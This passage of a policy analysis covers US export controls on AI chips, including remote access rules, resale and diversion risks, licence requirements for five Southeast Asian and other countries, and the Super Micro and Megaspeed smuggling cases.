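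Whether the past service was lawful matters even to an operator that drops its Chinese customers by February, because BIS can generally seek penalties for five years after a violation. If the service was lawful and nobody is moving any chips, it is unclear what the 90-day licence would authorise. BIS can still threaten "future export restrictions", since it can refuse an operator new chips without showing that the operator's past conduct was illegal. Some operators will wonder whether the February deadline is the "further notice" that, as Hogan Lovells explained, would end BIS's tolerance of chips that arrived without a licence.

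### The Remote Access Security Act

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate cloud services at all. As Stanciuc explained in August, BIS built its powers around the movement of physical goods, and a cloud contract need not move any. Tan is more confident about foreign data centres, arguing that BIS could always have restricted rentals from them by attaching conditions to the export of the chips, but for years chose not to.

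The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the most power over who uses a foreign data centre's chips when those chips are about to ship. A supplier that wants to send 1,000 B200s to Norway next month is plainly exporting them, and BIS may ask who will use them. Its authority is weaker over a Norwegian company that bought its chips in 2024, when no licence was necessary, and rents computing power to a Chinese customer in 2027. To intervene, BIS has to treat the new rental as a transfer of the chips within Norway. A court might accept that, but few companies will be able to ask one, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The question is most likely to reach a court when a company defends itself against a penalty.

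Congress has been trying to settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act. The Act would extend the export control statute to remote access to controlled chips, whether the data centre is abroad or in the United States, and let BIS punish violations with civil and criminal penalties. It would not restrict any rental by itself, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

A first version of the Act passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026 with support from both parties, but the Senate had still not passed it in early December. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted on 12 November that the Act or something like it would move forward, partly because its most influential opponent, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job as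 Nvidia's chief executive. He was back by 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the Act among legislation on the way. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the Senate has not passed the Act by then, its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress.

The Act is less urgent for foreign data centres now that BIS has gone ahead with the remote access rule without it, but it would still make a large difference for data centres in the United States.

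### Data centres in the United States

When Nvidia sells chips to an American cloud company for a data centre in Virginia, the sale is not an export because the chips stay in the country. According to Tan, this is true even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. BIS therefore has no export on which it could impose conditions about who rents the chips. ByteDance can rent B200s in Virginia and use them from Beijing, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also lawfully build its own data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

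The best available estimate of this route comes from a December 2026 report, described by Rogelberg, from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group founded by Konstantin Pilz. Pilz and his co-authors estimate that the route provides about 13% of the computing power that Chinese companies access remotely. They believe ByteDance uses most of it, and expect the company to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

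If those 60,000 chips were B200s and made up the whole American share, Chinese companies would be renting about 460,000 B200s worldwide. Measured by TPP, that is a little over a million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's figure. The range is so wide that the agreement may be luck, but it suggests that the estimates are not wildly inconsistent.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese spending on computing in American data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, according to Rogelberg. That figure is harder to reconcile with 60,000 chips, which would cost less than $5 billion at the $80,000 per chip implied by Tencent's deal in Japan. SemiAnalysis may also be counting buildings and power, or the full value of long-term contracts.

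Rogelberg notes that some of this capacity may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance keeps a minority stake, rather than train Chinese models. Chinese companies have made little use of American data centres so far, partly because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home, and partly because renting from foreign data centres was just as legal before the rule. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones.

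The H20 falls outside entry 3A090, so a foreign data centre can run any number of H20s for a Chinese customer without coming under section 744.24. The rule is also unclear about companies that sell a model's output instead of renting out machines. If a Singapore firm runs an open model on 1,000 H200s and a Chinese company buys most of the output, the Chinese company has arguably gained indirect access to the computing power, even though it never chose which program to run. BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, so the Singapore firm cannot safely assume that it is exempt.

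### The first effects on business

Nanos and colleagues described the rule's effects about two weeks after it came into force. Citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, they wrote that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

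SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, a total that also appears in the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure combines cancelled contracts with delayed ones that may go ahead once licences arrive. It also cannot isolate the effect of section 744.24, because the same rule introduced a licence requirement for the Southeast Asian countries where most of the delays and cancellations are. A server maker that stops shipping to Malaysia may just be waiting for that licence.

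SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training their models at home and running them abroad. That would suit companies with foreign users, who get faster answers from nearby machines. Inference is also easier than training to divide among small sites. But an inference service for a Chinese company also needs a licence if it exceeds the threshold, so this would work best in data centres that stay small and unlinked.

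### Whether to control access at all

The basic case for controlling remote access is consistency. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He was describing remote access as an intended "feature" of earlier policy, and was not asking for limits on it. But if he is right, it is hard to see why selling 15,000 B200s to Tencent should need a licence when renting them to Tencent does not.

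Supporters also argue that the computing power matters. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who do not pay, to save scarce computing power. This suggests that computing power matters, although American companies limit free users too. McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology base the security argument in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* on procurement documents from China's armed forces.

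Those documents are better evidence of what the military wants than of what it would rent. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions need chips on the spot, while training and intelligence analysis can run in a cloud. Even for those tasks, a military service would take a risk by uploading secret data to a foreign company's machines. The likelier danger is that a commercial developer trains a strong model on rented chips and brings the weights home, where the armed forces adapt them.

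A single rental can be large enough to matter, although one argument against control is that individual rentals are too small. By TPP, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells have about two and a half times the arithmetic speed of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. Tan writes that INF Tech's chips could fine-tune a leading model but were orders of magnitude too few to train one. That is true if the comparison is with the largest American training runs, but a Chinese developer does not have to match those to produce a useful model.

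The worry about retaliation is better founded, as the dispute over the Affiliates Rule and rare earths showed. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and could restrict exports again. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Washington as choosing between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly. It considers a middle course most likely. An operator deciding whether to end a seven-year contract has to guess whether the rule will last that long.

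Other governments may object too. Washington now decides which tenants may use data centres in Malaysia and Japan, and BIS has said it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Tan thinks foreign data centres might turn to Chinese chips to avoid the burden of checking customers. China has few chips to spare at present, so this is more of a concern for later in the decade.

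Another argument for letting Chinese companies rent computing power in American data centres is that it could provide intelligence. American agencies can lawfully demand information about foreign customers from American cloud companies, so a Chinese developer that trains in Virginia may reveal something about its abilities. How much is uncertain, because providers say they generally do not look at customers' work. The argument also does little to justify leaving foreign-owned data centres unrestricted, since American agencies have less legal power there. If anything, it supports the rule's perhaps unintended effect of leaving American data centres as the easiest place for a Chinese company to rent.

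Huang's claim of "largely no difference" also omits the provider's ability to cut off a tenant. The United States would have more control over an H200 rented under licence in Norway, to a named tenant and by a provider that keeps logs, than over one sold under licence to a buyer in Shanghai.

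## Resale and the loss of sight of the final buyer

A company that rents out an H200 keeps the chip and can see who logs in. After a sale, it usually can't see who uses the chip, and the buyer may resell it to someone the company has never heard of. Much of this trade is lawful. Resale is a distributor's ordinary business, and data centres replace their servers every few years and sell the old ones.

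### One crate of servers

"Resale" is a commercial term. The EAR regulate reexports from one foreign country to another and in-country transfers to a new user or use, whether or not anyone has sold the item.

The table tracks one crate containing a server with eight H200s. None of the recipients has an American or Chinese parent company, and the last column is based only on the destination.

| What happens to the crate | Term in the EAR | US licence needed in December 2026 |
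|---|---|---|
| A server maker in Texas ships it to a distributor in Singapore | Export | Yes |
| The distributor sells it to a data centre in Malaysia | Reexport | Yes |
| The data centre sells it to a Malaysian university | In-country transfer | Yes |
| The university moves it to its own campus in Thailand | Reexport, although nobody has sold anything | Yes |
| The university sells it to a company in Norway | Reexport | No |
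| That company sells it to another Norwegian company | In-country transfer | No |

Any of these steps can also be diversion, if the server goes to a user, place or use that the rules did not allow. Diversion can happen through sales outside China, although people usually picture a shipment to China. The Malaysian data centre would have diverted the server if it had sold it to the university without the required licence, perhaps because it had missed a two-week-old rule. The sales in Norway would need a licence if the buyer had a parent company in Shanghai.

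### Who still knows where the chips are

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 40 servers, with 320 H200s, through a distributor in Singapore, and every licence is in order.

Nvidia classifies the chips and checks the server maker that buys them. It knows each chip's serial number and which server maker received it. It may also learn who the final customer is, especially on a large order, but it usually gets the name from companies that want the sale to go through.

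Once the server maker builds the chips into servers, they fall under entry 4A090 instead of 3A090, but the controls are no looser. If the server maker exports the servers itself, it normally applies for the licence and must name the purchaser, any intermediaries, the company that finally receives the goods and the end user. On shipments from the United States, its invoice must state that the buyer may not resell the goods elsewhere without US authorisation. It must also inform companies further down the supply chain, in writing, of any licence conditions that bind them.

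The distributor knows the customer but may never see the servers, which can go straight from the factory to the data centre. If the customer backs out, the distributor can't offer the servers to another Malaysian firm under the same licence.

After delivery, the people at the data centre know most about where the servers are, but the operator often doesn't own them. In November, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking imports by Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Speedmatrix was a tenant in Malaysian data centres and brought its own servers and AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). An operator knows how much power a tenant's racks draw, but may not know which chips are in them or notice at once when the tenant removes some.

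Some years later, the cloud company sells its servers to a used-equipment dealer, which resells them, perhaps one at a time. Like the first exporter, the dealer has to classify the goods, check the buyer and get any required licence, but it may have no contact with Nvidia and no copy of the original licence. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still falls under 3A090.a despite its age because its TPP is 4,992. The EAR generally require companies to keep records for five years, and large cloud companies expect to use their servers for about five or six, so the first seller may have lawfully discarded its records by the time the servers are resold.

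Dealers may sell advanced chips to countries where no restriction applies, but WireScreen, a company that sells supply-chain data, notes in *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (2026) that such resales are often opaque. The rules are clear for part of the second-hand market. WireScreen found dozens of Chinese vendors listing H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips on the shopping site AliExpress, usually with storage in warehouses in Hong Kong or elsewhere abroad. A listing doesn't prove that the vendor has the chip, but US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the vendor does have one there, someone should have had a licence to send it.

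Together, these companies could trace most of the 320 chips. Nvidia has the serial numbers, the server maker can match chips to servers, the distributor has the customer's file and the data centre has a plan of its racks. But they have little commercial reason to combine these records, and their contracts often forbid it.

### Why an honest reseller can look like a front company

A front company buys in its own name for someone who could not lawfully buy. Suppose a Singapore firm with six employees and no data centre orders 200 servers. It could be an honest reseller, which buys for its customers. A reseller may pay with its customers' deposits, so its order can be far larger than its own capital. It may also be reluctant to name those customers in case the supplier sells to them directly. A front company can look the same in all these respects, and both can produce registration papers, a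 bank account and a signed end-use statement.

One of BIS's red flags for AI chips is a buyer that entered the market only after October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of the companies that now rent out AI chips started, or changed their business, because of the boom that followed. The red flag therefore also applies to a lot of honest newcomers.

Evidence from further down the chain is more useful. The seller can ask the data centre directly whether it expects the servers and ask the final customer to confirm the order. An honest reseller can often arrange this under a confidentiality agreement.

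An official site visit proves less than it seems to. Malaysia's ministry said its visits to sites where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine industry monitoring and did not clear the company. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reported that officials in Indonesia who inspected the premises of Megaspeed's subsidiary found unused racks without the processors that should have been in them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A seller could have held a genuine lease for that site and still not known where the chips were.

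### The licence requirement for five countries

In November, BIS responded by requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for transfers within each country. The requirement for transfers matters most for resale. Until 19 November, a dealer in Kuala Lumpur could in practice sell a used H200 server to a local firm without US government approval, as long as neither the buyer nor the use was restricted.

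The Bureau of Industry and Security gives diversion as its reason. Its summary describes the risk in the five countries as "higher-than-normal", and a later passage makes the stronger claim that it is "unacceptable". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect could qualify for a 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster.

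The requirement doesn't apply if the company that finally receives or uses the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and someone files the required reports. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor has to file them. So if a Singapore distributor sells servers to Microsoft for a data centre in Malaysia, the distributor, not Microsoft, has to file the reports.

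This exclusion covers only the sale to Microsoft. Microsoft would need a licence to resell the servers to a Malaysian company. The exclusion also removes only the licence requirement based on destination. A company with offices in California and a parent in Shenzhen might satisfy the exclusion's wording, but selling to it would still require a licence under the headquarters test.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could go on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. BIS's summary doesn't define "tolerate", so a government that investigates every case it finds, but has too few inspectors to find most of them, can't be sure whether the term applies to it.

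### Objections to the choice of countries and the cost

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence. It also raises the question of how much diversion a new licence requirement would stop beyond what better enforcement of the old rules would. A country can be a busy trading hub, as Singapore is, without tolerating smuggling.

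BIS can fairly reply that it bases a licence requirement on risk, without accusing a government, and that some of the evidence may be intelligence that officials can't publish. The investigations into Megaspeed and its affiliates make it fairly easy to guess why Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia are on the list, but Brazil's inclusion is much harder to explain. BIS's press release doesn't mention any of the five countries, though BIS could presumably have published a rough count of suspected cases in each without revealing its sources.

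The rules would also burden lawful buyers. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) relied on an unnamed source in the Thai technology industry, who expected slower purchasing, more spending on customer checks and less revenue because data centres would have to turn some customers away. The same source expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to gain, because their shipments can qualify for the exclusion and some customers will prefer a more certain supply.

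A lot of money depends on how long licences take. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once Washington officially communicated them. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance for companies. Singapore wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to Ng's *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (2026).

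There is a reasonable case for favouring American companies, because US investigators can demand records from a parent company in Seattle and punish it if servers disappear, which is much harder with a parent in Bangkok. But the exclusion makes no allowance for a Thai hospital that wants two servers and has no Chinese connection. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which many companies considered too strict, would have let that hospital buy them after a notice to BIS. That option appears to have been lost along with the rest of the rule.

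The affected governments have mostly objected to the rule's burden rather than its aim. Ang quotes Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr: "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods". Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, would not accept conditions that stop Chinese companies from investing and producing chips in his country. The five-country requirement contains no such condition, although tighter chip supplies could discourage the investment.

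### The law in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export, reexport or tranship high-performance American AI chips, or to send them through the country in transit. As of November 2026, importing them still did not require a permit. Giving customs officers false information about such goods is a separate offence.

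There is no import permit, so there is no register of importers to check against. Customs forms name the importer, but international tariff codes group AI servers with many ordinary computers. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of importers. According to AsiaOne, he asked how Washington could expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were. BIS should be able to compile much of this list from now on, since most shipments to Malaysia need either a licence or a report. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but the Commerce Secretary may release information from them in the national interest.

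Malaysia's position also changed quickly. On 13 November its trade ministry said it did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expected companies to take them into account. On 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule, Johari told data centres to comply with it. By December he was complaining that Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rule.

Singapore also says it does not enforce unilateral controls. Instead, it investigates dishonesty under its own law. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, and that no other country had asked them to. A buyer that tells an American server maker the machines will stay in Singapore, knowing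 they won't, may have defrauded the server maker whatever US law requires. Wong's *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that by 24 November Singapore was working with the United States on enforcement and checking end users and documents.

The fraud approach means Singapore doesn't have to enforce US foreign policy decisions, but it works only if someone lied. A reseller that openly told its supplier the servers were going to China might break US law without committing fraud in Singapore, though the supplier would then be unlikely to sell.

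Taiwan is a source of these goods as well as a transit point, since TSMC makes most of the chips there and Taiwanese companies build many of the servers. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export "strategic high-tech commodities". Exporters also need government approval to ship such goods to foreign parties on a government list, which has included Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, since June 2025. An exporter that ships without the required permission can therefore break Taiwanese law even if it hasn't lied to anyone. But the list does little to stop sales to buyers that haven't been added to it yet.

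### A bankrupt data centre

Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company goes bankrupt and its liquidator, who sells its assets to repay creditors, puts up for sale 125 used servers containing 1,000 H200s. The company lawfully bought the servers in 2025 without a licence, but each new sale must meet the rules in force at the time. The EAR contain no general exception for bankruptcies.

| Bidder | US licence | Malaysian permit |
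|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company | Needed | Not needed if the servers stay in Malaysia |
| An American cloud company, for its Malaysian site | Not needed if the liquidator files the reports | Not needed |
| A Norwegian company with no Chinese parent or large Chinese customers, for use in Norway | Not needed | Needed |
| A Chinese company, for use in Shanghai | Needed, with a presumption of denial | Needed |

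The two governments focus on different sales. Malaysia has no authority over the sale next door, and the United States requires no licence for the shipment to Norway, although the liquidator must still investigate any red flags about who is really buying.

The liquidator has to get the best price for creditors, and waiting for a licence lowers the price. Suppose the Malaysian company offers $20 million but will pay only the market price on the day the licence arrives. If used H200s lose 2% of their value each month and the licence takes six months, the company will pay about $17.7 million. An American company bidding $18 million today would win. A bank that has lent money against servers faces the same problem when it seizes them, which helps explain why banks paused loans to some data-centre projects after the rule came out.

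A bidder could also buy the whole company. If an investor from Shenzhen did this, the servers would stay in place and keep the same legal owner, but that owner would have a Chinese parent. A supplier would need a licence to send the company more H200s. It is unclear whether the takeover would itself change the end user and so count as a transfer of the 1,000 chips the company already has. The liquidator would be wise to ask BIS before signing.

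### A customer that changes after delivery

A distributor in Singapore delivers 50 servers to a cloud company in Bangkok, under a licence that names that company as the end user. Eight months later, a different Bangkok company writes that it now owns the servers and asks for the warranty to be put in its name.

The first Bangkok company made the transfer and should have obtained the licence. But even if the distributor had no sign of this plan when it shipped, it can't simply update the warranty and send spare parts, because the EAR also forbid servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred. It should ask the new owner who uses the servers and what authorised the sale. If nothing did, the distributor can't go ahead with the warranty or the parts, and it may tell BIS. The EAR don't generally require a company to report someone else's violation, although the conditions of a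 licence can.

The new owner may be harmless. If it is the Thai subsidiary of an American company, the sale could have gone ahead without a licence, but only if the first Bangkok company had filed the required reports, which it may not have known about. If it didn't file them, the distributor couldn't safely repair the servers, even though BIS was willing to let the new owner be supplied.

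## Smuggling cases and estimates of their scale

Criminal cases give outsiders a rare view of what a seller and a government knew when a doubtful order came in, because prosecutors must reconstruct the sale from messages, invoices and camera footage. Their account is one-sided until a court tests it, and few AI chip cases have reached that stage. The U.S. *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports a total of 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration by mid-November.

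### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a company in San Jose, California, that builds data-centre servers containing Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The indictment doesn't name Super Micro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

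The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, identified as Company-1, ordered servers in its own name and gave Super Micro false documents naming itself as the end user. The servers went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly sent them on to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them there.

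Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which the March press release gives an amount diverted. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. Much of the rest may also have gone to China, since prosecutors describe Company-1 as a pass-through, but the press release doesn't say how much.

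BIS may have had no licence application to review. Prosecutors have not named Company-1's country, but sales to local companies in Malaysia or Thailand, for example, generally needed no licence in 2025. If no licence was needed, the false papers only had to satisfy Super Micro.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, putting holds on shipments and beginning audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of managing the auditors' access and helping to produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

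In August 2025 Super Micro audited Company-1's stock at a rented warehouse. Prosecutors say that the defendants had staged thousands of non-working "dummy" servers at Company-1's storage sites, and that the real machines were already in China. The dummies were allegedly used again when the Commerce Department arranged an inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded people preparing them. The U.S. Department of Justice does not say whether the dummies fooled the inspectors. It announced the charges about three months after the inspection.

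### The superseding indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original. It adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026).

Shao allegedly financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments to China. One of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say he used his companies to conceal who the orders were for.

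By then Super Micro had already placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of official and press accounts, dates the hold to late February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun told Liaw Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks. They allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, writing that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

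In July 2025, Liaw allegedly pressed Shao to order 256 servers quickly. At eight chips per server, that would have been 2,048 chips. A hold on a customer's name offers little protection if a senior executive knowingly helps that customer order under another name.

The people and companies in the case stand in quite different positions:

| Person or company | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
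| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Faces charges; a fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei Shao | Faces charges; a fugitive |
| Super Micro | Faces no charges |
| Megaspeed | Faces no charges, but is on the Entity List |
| Nvidia | Prosecutors have not accused it of taking part |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it settles only his own guilt. A jury will have to decide separately what Liaw knew and did. No one in the case has yet been convicted at trial.

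In March, Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the people charged had deceived the company. The company cut ties with them, Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors began an investigation with outside lawyers. In December the company blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). However, one of the three had co-founded the company and sat on its board, so its compliance staff were trying to restrain someone far senior to them.

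### Megaspeed

Megaspeed split off from 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, in 2023, according to the New York Times. Kondi cites press reports that it had become the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports by 2025, and that it had a web of owners who may have ties to China. Bloomberg's analysis of customs records put the imports at roughly 136,000 chips. Dubitsky (2026), in *Nvidia*, a blog post calling for Jensen Huang's removal, repeats that count and cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate.

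These facts were good reasons to ask who controlled Megaspeed and whether the chips had stayed where the company said they were, but they don't show smuggling. Until November 2026, a Singapore company without a Chinese parent could buy chips for use in Malaysia and lawfully rent them to Alibaba. A loan from a large customer is a fairly normal way to pay for a data centre.

The U.S. Department of Commerce and Department of Justice say that Commerce had already opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. Singapore's police and customs began their own in February 2025. In May, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (not related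 to Jensen Huang).

The joint statement doesn't say what the agents found. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported in November, when inquiries were continuing, that Singapore's police had found no offence but had warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The December indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing.

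Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Some of those chips may have come from orders already under way, or from server makers and distributors that Nvidia did not control. Unlike the Entity List, Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia.

Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List only in late November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). For about two years before that, officials were suspicious enough to investigate Megaspeed, but a supplier checking the public list would not have found its name. The delay may be partly because a listing could have warned Megaspeed or damaged a criminal case.

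Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business", has procedures for complying with US export controls, and is carrying out an internal inquiry. The December indictment appears to be the first time US prosecutors have officially linked the company to smuggling, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

### What Nvidia said about diversion

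According to the charges in the Super Micro case, at least $510 million of servers left for China in the weeks around Jensen Huang's May 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was speaking to reporters at a trade show in Taipei, where he pointed out that the company's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and are hard to smuggle.

Huang may not have known about those servers, because Company-1 was Super Micro's customer and Super Micro's own compliance staff were allegedly being deceived. But the remark went well beyond what Nvidia could have verified about chips it had sold to server makers. Commerce also asked Nvidia for the Megaspeed records that month.

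By December 2026 his position had changed. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told senators on 3 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his prepared statement, he maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). He also testified that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Prosecutors unsealed the new indictment five days later.

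Those statements can all be true. A company can believe that smuggling happens somewhere and still lack proof against a particular customer, but the knowledge standard in the export rules does not require proof.

Nvidia checked on at least one customer, Megaspeed, and stopped selling to it after it resisted inspections. Forlini (2026), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*, reports Huang's explanation, and The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) gives the same reason. Refusing to open boxes doesn't prove that they are empty, but it is a serious red flag.

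Accounts differ on when Jensen Huang learned of the block. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he told Huang "right away", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang had told House investigators that he learned of it "quite a bit later". The discrepancy attracted attention because Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

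Nvidia responded to the December indictment by saying that it is cooperating with the government. The week before, it had delayed its quarterly report to investors while it examined possible export control violations. According to Oreskovic, Huang's broader defence is that chips probably leak from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", where Nvidia has little control. This fits the Super Micro allegations fairly well but fits Megaspeed less well, since Nvidia knew Megaspeed well enough to try to inspect its equipment.

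### Two cases with guilty pleas

In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that sent H100s and H200s to China. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the prosecutors, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million that originated in China. Prosecutors also announced charges against two other men, which were still unproven.

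Some of the buyers in that investigation allegedly told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so the supplier has less reason to ask where the chips will end up, and BIS sees nothing until someone files export papers. Even then, it may miss the shipment if the papers describe the chips as ordinary computer parts. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, so exporters can now apply to sell Chinese buyers one of the two types of chip that Hsu smuggled.

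The other case concerns chip design software. Cadence Design Systems, an American company, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling about $45 million of design tools to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university bought under another name, so checking that name against the list would not have identified it. But employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was. Prosecutors allege that people at Super Micro also had information that regulators lacked.

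### Checks on paper and on site

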